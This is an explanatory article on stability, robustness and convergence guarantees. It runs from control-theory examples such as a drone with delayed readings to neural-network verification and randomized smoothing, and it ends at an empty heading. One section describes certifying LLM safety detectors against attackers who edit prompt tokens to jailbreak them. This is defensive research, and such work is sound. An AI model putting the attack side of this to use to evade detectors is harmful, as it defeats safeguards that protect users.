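# Stability and robustness guarantees for AI systems and their limits

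## What stability, robustness and convergence mean

Stability, robustness and convergence are properties that mathematicians prove about systems that change over time. A stable system stays near its resting point after a small disturbance, a robust one keeps a stated behaviour when its circumstances change within a stated range, and a convergent process approaches a limit. A guarantee is a proved statement that such a property holds for every case in a stated set, under stated assumptions. Most of the vocabulary comes from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. Its central method goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov, who finished his thesis on the stability of motion in 1892 (Chen, 2024, *Stability of Nonlinear Systems*).

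Engineers now let language models set targets for robots, vehicles and industrial controllers, which people have long expected to come with stability proofs. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of these systems, Du and Chan (2026) write that the models "possess no native stability properties" and name the shortage of such proofs as the field's central open problem.

### The loop and its equilibrium

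A drone is meant to hover ten metres above the ground. The drone is the plant, the physical process under control. Its state is what we must know now to predict its future behaviour, given its future inputs. In a simple model, the state is just the height error x, in metres, which is positive when the drone is too high. A controller reads x and commands a vertical speed u. If the drone reaches that speed instantly, then dx/dt = u. The simplest sensible rule is u = −kx, where k is a positive constant called the gain. This rule sends the drone down when it is too high and up when it is too low. With k = 2 per second, an error of one metre produces a correction of two metres per second.

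Substituting the rule into the plant's equation gives dx/dt = −kx. This is a closed loop, because the controller's action changes the height and the height changes the controller's next action. Åström and Murray warn in their textbook on feedback that "simple causal reasoning about a feedback system is difficult", because each half affects the other, so one has to analyse the whole. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, write the general form for a loop that contains an AI agent as dx/dt = f(x, u, w) and y = h(x, w), where w stands for disturbances and y for the observation. The drone's equation omits w and y because it assumes still air and a perfect altimeter.

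An equilibrium is a state at which nothing changes, so dx/dt = 0. The drone has one, at x = 0. A pendulum has two, hanging down and balanced upright, but a small push is enough to make it fall from the upright one.

### Degrees of stability

An equilibrium is stable if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0, possibly much smaller than ε, such that every trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. The trajectory does not have to converge to the equilibrium. For example, the hanging position of a frictionless pendulum is stable, even though the pendulum keeps swinging with the same amplitude after a small push.

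Asymptotic stability also requires trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium to approach it over time. Exponential stability sets a minimum rate for that approach, requiring |x(t)| ≤ c|x(0)|e^(−λt) for some positive constants c and λ. The drone meets both requirements, since x(t) = x(0)e^(−2t). An error of one metre falls to 14 centimetres after one second and to under 2 centimetres after two. If the controller used u = −x³ instead, the equilibrium would still be asymptotically stable, but the same error would be 7 centimetres after a hundred seconds. Anyone who needs the drone back in place by a deadline needs exponential stability.

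A system that always returns to its resting point can still be unstable, because a small disturbance may first carry it far away. A drone of this kind would always get back to ten metres, but might first climb well above it. Suppose a point moves round a circle at speed 1 − cos θ, where θ is its angle. It can rest only at θ = 0, and it approaches that spot from every start, but if it starts just past zero, it travels almost the whole circle first. A classic case in the plane is Vinograd's example, which *Converging outer approximations to global attractors using semidefinite programming* (2020) cites as an attractor that is not stable.

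An equilibrium's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system returns to it. When the region contains every state, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable, as in the drone's equation. Åström and Murray work through a case where it doesn't, dx/dt = 2/(1 + x) − x, which has equilibria at 1 and −2. The state goes to 1 from any start above −1, but from −1.1 it goes to −2. An engineer who tested only positive starting values would never find the second equilibrium.

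### Lyapunov's direct method

We can find the drone's behavior by solving its equation, but for most systems nobody can write down the solution. Lyapunov's direct method doesn't need one. It examines how a well-chosen function of the state changes as the system evolves. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that the name "direct" distinguishes it from Lyapunov's "indirect" method, which examines a linear approximation of the system at the equilibrium.

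Take V(x) = x². It is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Along any trajectory of the drone,

dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = 2x · (−kx) = −2kx²,

which is negative unless x = 0. So V keeps falling until the error is gone. A function with these properties is a Lyapunov function, and it proves asymptotic stability. The geometry is simple. The curves on which V is constant form closed rings round the equilibrium, the system's motion crosses every ring inward, and a trajectory that has entered a ring cannot get out again.

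The calculation requires only that k is positive, so one line of algebra proves the result for every drone in the family, which no number of test flights could do.

If V never increases but does not always decrease, the conclusion is weaker. For the frictionless pendulum, the natural V is the total energy, and dV/dt is zero. This proves that the hanging position is stable but not that the pendulum returns to it, and without friction it does not. The method can also miss starting points that do return. In the textbook's example, V = ½(x − 1)² proves return only from starting points between −1 and 3, because its rings are symmetric about 1 and −1 is a barrier, but starting points above 3 return as well. The method also gives no recipe for finding V, and a failed search does not show whether the system is stable. Åström and Murray start from energy where a system has one, and researchers now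 train neural networks to propose candidates.

### A reading that arrives late

Suppose now that the controller acts on a reading that is T seconds old. AI components make this likely: Eslami and Yu put separate delays for inference and for calls to external tools into their equations, and Du and Chan treat a language model's response time as a delay in the loop. The drone's equation becomes

dx/dt = −k · x(t − T).

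The drone's current height no longer determines its future, because the controller is still acting on old readings, so the state now has to include every height from the last T seconds. The earlier proof no longer works either. With V = x², dV/dt = −2k · x(t) · x(t − T), which is positive whenever the drone has passed the target height but the controller is still using a reading from the other side. During those moments the controller pushes the drone further from the target.

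A broken proof does not show that the loop is unstable, so one has to look at the solutions. Try x(t) = e^(λt). Substituting gives λ = −k·e^(−λT), an equation with infinitely many complex roots. A root with a negative real part belongs to a motion that dies out, and one with a positive real part to a motion that grows. The border lies where λ = iω, a pure oscillation. Splitting the equation into real and imaginary parts yields cos(ωT) = 0 and ω = k·sin(ωT). The first solution is ωT = π/2 with ω = k, and hence

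kT = π/2.

The loop is asymptotically stable when the delay is below this value and unstable when it is above. For k = 2 the limit is π/4, about 0.79 seconds. The course notes *Delay equations in biology* derive the same limit for a population whose growth responds late to crowding, and simulate it with a rate of 2 and a delay of 0.8. The population cycles with a period of 3.31, compared with a predicted period of π, about 3.14.

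Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, describes how the error behaves at different delays. Up to kT = 1/e, a delay of 0.18 seconds for this drone, the error shrinks without changing sign if it starts out constant. Between 0.18 seconds and the limit of 0.79 seconds, the drone overshoots repeatedly, by less each time. At the limit it can swing forever, and beyond it the swings grow without bound. Doubling the gain k makes the drone react faster but halves the delay T it can tolerate.

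### Safe sets and disturbances

Often the question is whether the drone can hit something. Suppose there is a branch 50 centimetres below the hover height, so the safe set is all states with x ≥ −0.5. A set is invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. With fresh readings, the safe set is invariant because the controller commands an upward speed of one metre per second at its edge, which keeps the drone from crossing.

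Now let T be 0.7 seconds. The loop is still asymptotically stable, but if the drone has been holding one metre above the target when the controller switches on, it keeps descending on old readings and would turn round only at 0.9 metres below the target. It hits the branch before it can settle at the equilibrium. A drone can also stay in the safe set without being stable, by wandering about above the branch and never settling, so stability and invariance need separate proofs.

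Wind needs a further notion. Add a disturbance d to the drone's speed, with fresh readings again: dx/dt = −kx + d. While the wind blows, the error need not go to zero, and asking for asymptotic stability is asking too much. Input-to-state stability asks instead that

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |d| so far).

The error never exceeds the sum of two terms. The first depends on the starting error and decays to zero over time. The second depends only on the strongest disturbance so far, and shrinks to zero as that disturbance does. For the drone, the inequality is |x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|e^(−kt) + D/k, where D is the speed of the strongest gust. With k = 2, a vertical wind of up to 0.4 metres per second causes an error of at most 20 centimetres in the long run. The proof again uses V = x². Since dV/dt = −2kx² + 2xd ≤ −kx² + d²/k, V falls whenever |x| is greater than |d|/k.

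A linear system like the drone's that settles in still air always has this property, but a nonlinear one may not, as *Introduction to input-to-state stability* (Dashkovskiy, 2025) points out. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* gives the counterexample dx/dt = −arctan(x) + u, where u is now the disturbance. With u = 0, every trajectory returns to zero. But the restoring term never exceeds π/2, about 1.57, however large the error grows, so under a steady push of 2 the state drifts off forever, at no less than 0.43 per second. Real motors have a top speed, so this is the usual case in practice, and a proof for a drone with limited motors has to include a limit on the wind.

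Sontag also shows that input-to-state stability is useful for building systems out of parts, because if one input-to-state stable system feeds another, the chain is input-to-state stable too. If the second also feeds back into the first, the result needs an extra condition on how strongly each amplifies the other's output.

### Robustness against what

A behaviour is robust if it persists under every change in a stated set. Without that set, "robust" has no definite meaning, and a slightly different set can change whether the behaviour is robust.

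The delay example shows how slight the difference can be. The limit of 0.79 seconds assumes a constant delay, but networks and language models take varying amounts of time to respond. *Yorke and Wright 3/2-stability theorems from a unified point of view*, by Liz, Tkachenko and Trofimchuk, cites a theorem by Myshkis for delays that vary but never exceed a maximum h. Under this theorem, the loop is exponentially stable if kh < 3/2, and this bound cannot be raised. For k = 2, the limit drops from 0.79 to 0.75 seconds.

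An adversary who controls the delay can show where the difference comes from. Suppose the maximum delay is 0.77 seconds and the drone is at a peak, one metre too high. The adversary freezes the reading at that moment, so the controller keeps commanding two metres per second downward for 0.77 seconds, which leaves the drone 0.54 metres too low. The adversary then lets the readings run with the full lag. The controller now responds to the delayed readings from the descent and pushes the drone down another half metre, to 1.04 metres too low, where it turns. The adversary refreshes the reading and freezes it again, and the same thing happens in the other direction, with each swing 4 per cent larger than the last.

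The same drone settles with any constant delay up to 0.77 seconds, so testing every fixed delay in that range would reveal no problem. *Delay Differential Systems with Time-Varying Delay* (Louisell, 2001) constructs a similar system, which is exponentially stable for each constant value its delay can take but has unbounded solutions when the delay varies among those values. The gain and phase margins, which are control engineers' standard measures of such tolerance, are also defined for particular sets of changes.

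### Convergence, and of what

A sequence converges to a limit if, for every positive tolerance, all terms from some point on lie within that tolerance of the limit. In AI, the sequence may be the successive parameters of a model in training, or the successive strategies of programs that play against each other. The definition allows any finite number of early terms to be far from the limit, so a convergence claim without a rate has little practical use.

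A convergence claim should specify which sequence converges. The running average of +1, −1, +1, −1, … goes to zero, although the sequence itself does not converge. Similarly, the drone with a delay of exactly π/4 seconds swings up and down forever, although its average height tends to ten metres.

This gap appears throughout the theory of learning in games. Suppose both players in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, use no-regret algorithms. With such an algorithm, the average amount per round by which a player falls short of its best fixed choice in hindsight goes to zero. The players' average strategies then converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that the strategies actually played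 may meanwhile cycle or behave chaotically. Last-iterate convergence means that those strategies themselves converge.

A last-iterate convergence theorem has a loophole if it covers only a final round fixed in advance, because an algorithm can play any strategies before that round and then output the average of its past play. Cai and colleagues therefore require the bound to hold at every round. Best-iterate convergence is weaker. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) defines it as requiring only that some subsequence of the strategies approach equilibrium.

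### Why one property does not bring the others

A system can converge to a bad state. If a drone is meant to hover at ten metres but its altimeter reads three metres too high, it settles at seven metres. It converges there quickly and exponentially, which the Lyapunov function V = (x + 3)² correctly proves, where x is the drone's height relative to its target. The proof does not establish that seven metres is a desirable height. Likewise, the convergence of a training run does not establish that the resulting model is desirable.

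A system can be stable but fragile. With k = 2 and a constant delay of 0.78 seconds, the drone is asymptotically stable, but six more milliseconds of delay make it unstable.

A system can be robust but useless. A controller that commands zero speed whatever the altimeter reads is unaffected by any delay or sensor fault, but it never corrects anything. Similarly, if a classifier labels every image "cat", no alteration of the image can change its output. Robustness figures are therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of how well the system does its job.

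### The four parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee has four parts: the property, the set of cases it covers, the assumptions, and whether it is certain or holds with a stated probability. For the drone with late readings, the property is that the height error goes to zero. The guarantee covers every starting error and every constant delay below π/4 seconds. It assumes that k = 2, the air is still, the altimeter is accurate and the drone follows its speed commands immediately. Under these assumptions, the guarantee is certain.

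A convergence rate can depend on whether the guarantee holds in expectation or with high probability, a distinction that usually gets too little scrutiny. Cai and colleagues compare results for players who observe only their own payoffs. For one earlier family of algorithms, the known bound on the distance from equilibrium after T rounds shrinks roughly as T^(−1/6) in expectation, but only as T^(−1/8) with high probability. The expectation bound applies to the average over many runs, while the high-probability bound applies to nearly every run, so the slower rate is more relevant to someone who gets only one run.

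Product descriptions make claims such as "the agent is stable" that leave unclear both what is stable and what "stable" means. For a loop with an agent, Eslami and Yu's full state comprises the plant's state, the agent's memory, its adjustable parameters, the controller currently in use, the arrangement of its workflow and its goal. A proof that the plant's state is stable does not establish that the other five are. Åström and Murray describe stability in their opening chapter as "bounded disturbances give bounded errors" and later define it in Lyapunov's sense. Sontag's example is stable in Lyapunov's sense but does not meet the earlier description.

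Suppose that the agent is a language model that sends the drone a target height every ten seconds during a ten-minute flight, and that the fast controller from before, with fresh readings, flies the drone to each height it receives. The correct target is always ten metres. Du and Chan model an error in the message as a disturbance acting on the loop, with a bound on the probability that the error exceeds a given size. They call their general result a design template and "not a theorem", because each system needs its own assumptions. For this system, the claim could read as follows.

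| Part | "The agent is stable", rewritten |
|---|---|
| Property | From the third second to the end of the flight, the drone is within 0.31 metres of the right height |
| Cases | Every starting error up to 2 metres, every flight of up to ten minutes |
| Assumptions | k = 2, fresh and accurate readings, still air, exact obedience to speed commands; each message is wrong by more than 0.3 metres with probability at most 1 in 6,000 |
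| Certainty | Probability of at least 99 per cent per flight |

The 0.31 metres comes from the input-to-state inequality, which adds 0.3 metres for the worst tolerated message to what remains of the starting error after three seconds, 2e^(−6) metres, or about half a centimetre. The 99 per cent comes from adding the failure chances of 60 messages, 1 in 6,000 each, which gives at most a 1 per cent chance of failure per flight. If the agent's maker can guarantee only 99 per cent reliability per message, the same sum allows a failure in up to 60 per cent of flights. Both agents could be described as "reliable 99 per cent of the time", so a buyer can't tell them apart without asking whether the figure refers to messages or to flights.

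## Certifying a network's output against changes in its input

The drone's guarantee assumed an accurate altimeter. If the drone instead estimates its height by running a neural network on a camera image, someone has to prove that the estimate is accurate. This is hard because a change to the image too small for a person to notice can change the network's output. Attackers search for such inputs, known as adversarial examples, but failing to find one does not prove that none exist.

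A robustness certificate for a classifier proves that no input in a stated region changes the label. The region is usually a box around a chosen input x₀, containing every input whose entries each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. The classifier picks the label with the highest score, so the certificate must show that the score of the label picked at x₀ minus any other label's score stays above zero throughout the box. A positive lower bound on each of these differences over the box proves this.

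### Interval bounds

A network alternates weighted sums with simple nonlinear steps. The most common nonlinear step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Two such units make a tiny network with one input:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

The output y rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so its true range is [0, 1]. Suppose we want to prove that y is never below 0 without drawing the graph, since we can't graph a network with thousands of inputs.

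Interval bound propagation passes a range through the network one operation at a time. For x in [0, 2], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2]. Since x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. The difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) therefore lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. That range is correct but too wide to prove the claim. The difference could reach −1 only if x were 0 in the first unit and 2 in the second, and the calculation ignores that both units receive the same x.

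The excess in interval bounds can compound from step to step. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give a two-dimensional system that rotates its state and shrinks it by 15 per cent at every step, while an input of size at most ε perturbs it. The state never gets further than 4.7ε from zero. But interval propagation has to enclose each rotated box in a larger upright one, so after 20 steps its bound on each coordinate is 93ε and still growing.

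### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. In the example, x is never negative, so ReLU(x) is simply x. The second unit's input z = x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, and over that range ReLU(z) lies below the line (z + 1)/2, which equals x/2. Hence

y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0,

which proves the claim. For an upper bound on y we need a line below the second ReLU, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 will do. Choosing α = 0 gives y ≤ x, which can be as large as 2, while α = 1 gives y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1, the exact answer. Good slopes matter, and the verifier α,β-CROWN tunes them by gradient ascent, which is the "α" in its name.

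Making the same substitutions layer by layer in a larger network gives a linear function a·x + b that is a lower bound on the network's output. The minimum of this function over the box is a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …), which a computer can calculate immediately.

### Branch-and-bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the region and bound each piece separately. Splitting at x = 1 lets even the interval method prove that y never goes below 0. On [0, 1], the second unit outputs zero, so y lies in [0, 1]. On [1, 2], the two units' outputs lie in [1, 2] and [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 2].

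Linear bounds sometimes need splitting too. If x ranges over [−1, 2], each unit can be on or off, and the best lower bound from straight lines is −1/3, although the true minimum is still 0. Splitting the range at x = 0 proves the lower bound of 0, because both units output zero when x ≤ 0 and the earlier proof applies when x ≥ 0.

Branch-and-bound repeats this step, discarding each piece it has proved and splitting the rest, until no pieces remain or it finds a counterexample. It can split the input range when the network has few inputs, but with many inputs it usually picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and treats the two signs as separate cases. The "β" in α,β-CROWN refers to how it builds these sign constraints into the linear bounds. Given enough time, the procedure always reaches an answer for a ReLU network, but k ReLUs with undetermined signs can produce 2^k cases.

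### What the tools can prove

Researchers compare verifiers every year at VNN-COMP. In 2026, the organisers ran thirteen tools on cloud machines of equal cost (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. On one benchmark, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 problems but finished with −3,270 points because it received 86 penalties.

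| Tool | Solved, of 3,373 | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

These results are from the main track. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. Vibecheck is new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It finds most of the counterexamples but only about a quarter of the proofs, which gives a rough idea of how much branch-and-bound adds.

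A solved share of 94 per cent is weak evidence about networks in general. More than a third of the problems α,β-CROWN solved were ones where the property is false. Nearly a third of all the problems come from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change.

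The vision transformers are much smaller, at about 70,000 parameters, but much harder to verify. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, multiply uncertain quantities together, and straight-line bounds on these products are loose. The two in the competition have two and three layers and sort about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly into ten classes. Each colour value may change by at most 1/255, a single step of brightness. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties, from a set that excluded the easiest images.

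A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200. That figure is hard to check, because the organisers can refute a false proof only with a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find one. Some tools also report "proofs" that don't prove the property. SobolBox infers that a property holds from sampled outputs, an approach its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound", and NNV has a mode based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

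### Proofs and rounding

The bounds above assume exact arithmetic, but computer chips round their results. Rounding errors depend on the order of the additions, so two machines can compute different outputs from the same network and input. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance admitted more counterexamples, each of which could cause another tool's proof to be marked wrong. SobolBox went from 55 wrong answers to 437, and NNV from none to 19.

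Allowing a tolerance on inputs can also change the problem being checked. If a property holds throughout a box but fails just outside it, one tool can prove the property while another returns a point slightly outside the box, and a judge who allows the tolerance has to accept both results. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore require every counterexample to lie exactly inside the region, and they rerun the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample cannot count against another tool's proof.

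The reference run also rounds, so borderline cases are still decided by convention. Whether the verifier accounts for rounding matters most to a buyer. PyRAT accounts for it when running on an ordinary processor. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates hold for the network in real arithmetic, not for a deployed 32-bit version.

### Randomized smoothing

Unlike bound propagation, which needs every weight of the network, randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, and its certificates hold only with a stated confidence. It runs the network many times, each time adding new Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the input. The smoothed classifier outputs the label that is most probable under the noise.

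Let p be the probability of that label. If an attacker moves the input by a distance d, measured in the ordinary Euclidean way, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. When d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out how much in 2019, and Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) rederive the result in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. After the move, the label's probability is at least

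Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The worst case is a network whose decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's move. The label keeps its majority while this expression exceeds ½, which holds for every d below the certified radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the formula uses a lower bound estimated from samples. If 459 noisy copies all receive the same label, we can state with 99 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.99, because a smaller p would produce such a run less than 1 per cent of the time. If the bound on p is valid, every attack within the radius fails, so the only uncertainty comes from the sampling. But the confidence applies to each input separately. Over 50 inputs, the chance that at least one certificate is invalid can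 be as high as 50 per cent, which we get by adding the individual chances, as we did for the drone's messages. To have 99 per cent confidence in all 50 together, each needs 99.98 per cent.

Certifying a larger radius takes many more samples. Doubling R to 2.33 with the same noise takes about 2.8 million, all classified the same way. More noise also enlarges the radius, but it obscures the image and lowers p. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it does not cover a product that runs the network once on the clean input.

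### What the certified region leaves out

A certificate covers only the region checked around a particular input. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. A new image in deployment has no certificate until someone runs the verifier on it, and a certificate proves that the label is constant throughout the region but not that it is correct.

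Verification tools can check broader properties of networks with few inputs. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that use five numbers describing the situation to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The properties checked for it cover whole ranges of flight situations instead of tiny boxes around examples. In 2026 the leading three tools settled all 186 problems, showing that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47.

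The choice of distance can also make a small guarantee look large. When colour values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a VGG-16 image allows each to change by 0.003, less than a single step of brightness. Shadows, rain and a turned camera change an image by far more. Verifiers can model such changes directly, but only over small regions. VNN-COMP's MetaRoom benchmark covers real camera movement, but with shifts of only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

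Robustness also tends to reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers that were trained to be certifiable by verifiers, using the same ten-class images as the vision transformers. "Wide" marks the larger version of each network.

| Allowed change per colour value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
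| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Training for the larger region lowers ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. At 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the other network but has lower certified accuracy, partly because the verifier runs out of time more often. Low certified accuracy can therefore result from a weak verifier as well as a fragile network.

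### Language models

A language model turns each token of text (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Bound propagation needs a continuous region, so it usually works with boxes around the embeddings. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply bound propagation to the whole of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. They know of no earlier end-to-end verification of a model this large.

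The certificate relies on an error term estimated by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor, because the provable bound is far looser. A search for counterexamples found none, but the result is weaker than a proof. The certified radii, 0.001 to 0.002, are also only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest swap of one token for another, so the certified region contains no text other than the original. The result measures how steady the model's computation is and does not cover reworded prompts.

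Other work gets stronger proofs by changing or shrinking the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in a model of GPT-2's size with a small symbolic program and proves properties of it over 1,280 prompts, but this "does not verify unmodified GPT-2". Xie and Alanwar study small state-space models, which read text of any length while storing a state of fixed size. They certify that a document keeps its label no matter how many times an attacker repeats an altered passage before it. On one task, their best models have such certificates and are more than 80 per cent accurate. This matters because attackers use long contexts against language models.

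Smoothing reaches much larger models, and it can count changes in tokens, which real attackers make. Chen and colleagues certify safety detectors, models that judge whether a prompt is harmful. In one version, the system hides each token with probability β before the detector reads the prompt. If an attacker changes d tokens, all of them are hidden with probability β^d, and then the detector receives exactly what it would have received from the original. So if it flags the original with probability p, it flags the altered prompt with probability at least

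p − (1 − β^d).

If p = 0.99 and the detector must flag the altered prompt at least half the time, the certificate covers six changed tokens with β = 0.9, but the detector then has to recognise a harmful request with nine tenths of it missing. With β = 0.5, the certificate doesn't cover even one changed token.

Replacing tokens with random ones works at least as well. Chen and colleagues use this method to certify a detector built on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. A Llama-3-8B detector reaches 6.41, but only for changes inside a padded area at the end. Certifying against longer additions is problematic in principle, because a twenty-token suffix can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and a good detector should then change its answer.

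*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) also measures input changes by the number of token edits, and its classifier abstains when the vote among the samples is inconclusive. *CluCERT* (2025) bases its certificates on synonym substitution. For accidental rather than hostile changes to a prompt, *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) offers a weaker guarantee that allows a stated share of failures, 10 per cent in its tests. It finds that unmodified models meet this guarantee only to a limited extent.

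Almost all of these certificates concern a label or a single next token. Chen and colleagues formulate one for complete answers, in which a judge rates each answer as safe or unsafe, but they expect it to be difficult in practice and certify only detectors. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that handle both images and text, likewise reports that current guarantees largely do not cover text generation and instruction-following. The language model that sends the drone its target heights is one of the systems without such a guarantee. The earlier claim requires that each message have at most a 1 in 6,000 chance of being wrong by more than 0.3 metres, and for now that figure has to come from measurement.

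## Proving that a learned controller is stable

A certificate for a network's output covers a single calculation, but a controller repeats its calculation many times a second. Small errors can build up even if every output stays within its certified bounds, so a stability proof has to cover the whole closed loop.

Suppose the plant follows dx/dt = g(x, u) and a trained network π sets the command, u = π(x). The combined system is then dx/dt = f(x), where f(x) = g(x, π(x)). After training, π is fixed, so f is an ordinary function of the state and Lyapunov's method applies to it. The method requires a Lyapunov function V, which nobody can guess from thousands of weights, so researchers train a second network to serve as V.

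### Training the certificate

The engineer first fixes a model f of the closed loop and a domain, usually a box around the equilibrium at x = 0. V must then be zero at the equilibrium, and at every other state in the domain it must satisfy

V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0.

Here ∇V is the gradient, the list of V's slopes in each direction, and the second inequality is the decrease condition, since ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory. To train V, a program samples N states from the domain and penalises violations. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, minimise

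V(0)² + (1/N) Σ φ(−V(xᵢ)) + (1.5/N) Σ φ(∇V(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)),

where φ(z) = ln(1 + e^(8z))/8 is a smoothed ReLU. It is almost zero when z is well below zero and almost equal to z when z is well above. At z = 0 it is still 0.09, so a state that only just meets a condition adds a small penalty, which pushes V away from the borderline.

A low loss shows only that V behaves well at the sampled states. A verifier therefore searches the whole domain for violations, the program adds any it finds to the training data, and training resumes. The loop ends when the verifier proves that there are no violations, and this proof holds regardless of how V was found. The verifier must be complete, meaning that given enough time it either finds a violation or proves that there is none. This procedure is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. University of Waterloo's *Who watches the AI watchman?* also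 describes a neural network learning the proof and a logic-based system checking it.

### A system without a polynomial certificate

Consider the system

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂.

Every trajectory converges to the origin, because x₂ decays by itself and x₁ shrinks once x₂ is below 1. Before neural networks, researchers usually looked for a polynomial V. A computer can search efficiently for a V where V and −dV/dt are both sums of squared polynomials (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013, *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*), but for this system the search fails at every degree.

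The reason is that x₁ can grow enormously before it shrinks. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) gives the solution:

x₁(t) = x₁(0) · e^(−t) · e^(x₂(0)(1 − e^(−t))), x₂(t) = x₂(0) · e^(−t).

From the starting point (k, k), the state reaches (e^(k−1), 1) at time ln k. For k = 10, x₁ climbs from 10 to about 8,100. *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) needs only two such points to rule out every polynomial. As k increases, a polynomial V grows like a power of k at the first point but like a power of e^(k−1) at the second, so for large k it must have risen along the way. (If V happens to be constant along the line x₂ = 1, starting from (k, ck) for another positive c gives the same contradiction.)

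A logarithm tames this growth. Take V = ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂², which is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. Along a trajectory,

dV/dt = 2x₁(−x₁ + x₁x₂)/(1 + x₁²) − 2x₂².

With s = x₁²/(1 + x₁²), which lies between 0 and 1, this becomes

dV/dt = −2(x₂² − s·x₂ + s) = −2[(x₂ − s/2)² + s(1 − s/4)].

Neither term in the square brackets can be negative. The second is zero only if x₁ = 0, and then the first is x₂², so dV/dt is negative everywhere except at the origin. As the state moves from (10, 10) to (8100, 1), V falls from 104.6 to 19.

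Close to the origin, a polynomial Lyapunov function is enough, because V = x₁² + x₂² decreases wherever x₂ is below 1. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) constructs a different system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function on any neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Ahmadi and Parrilo had conjectured that stable homogeneous systems, in which every term has the same degree, always have a polynomial Lyapunov function. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) refutes this with a cubic system in two variables. Neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, so this particular limit does not apply to them.

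### How hard the problem is

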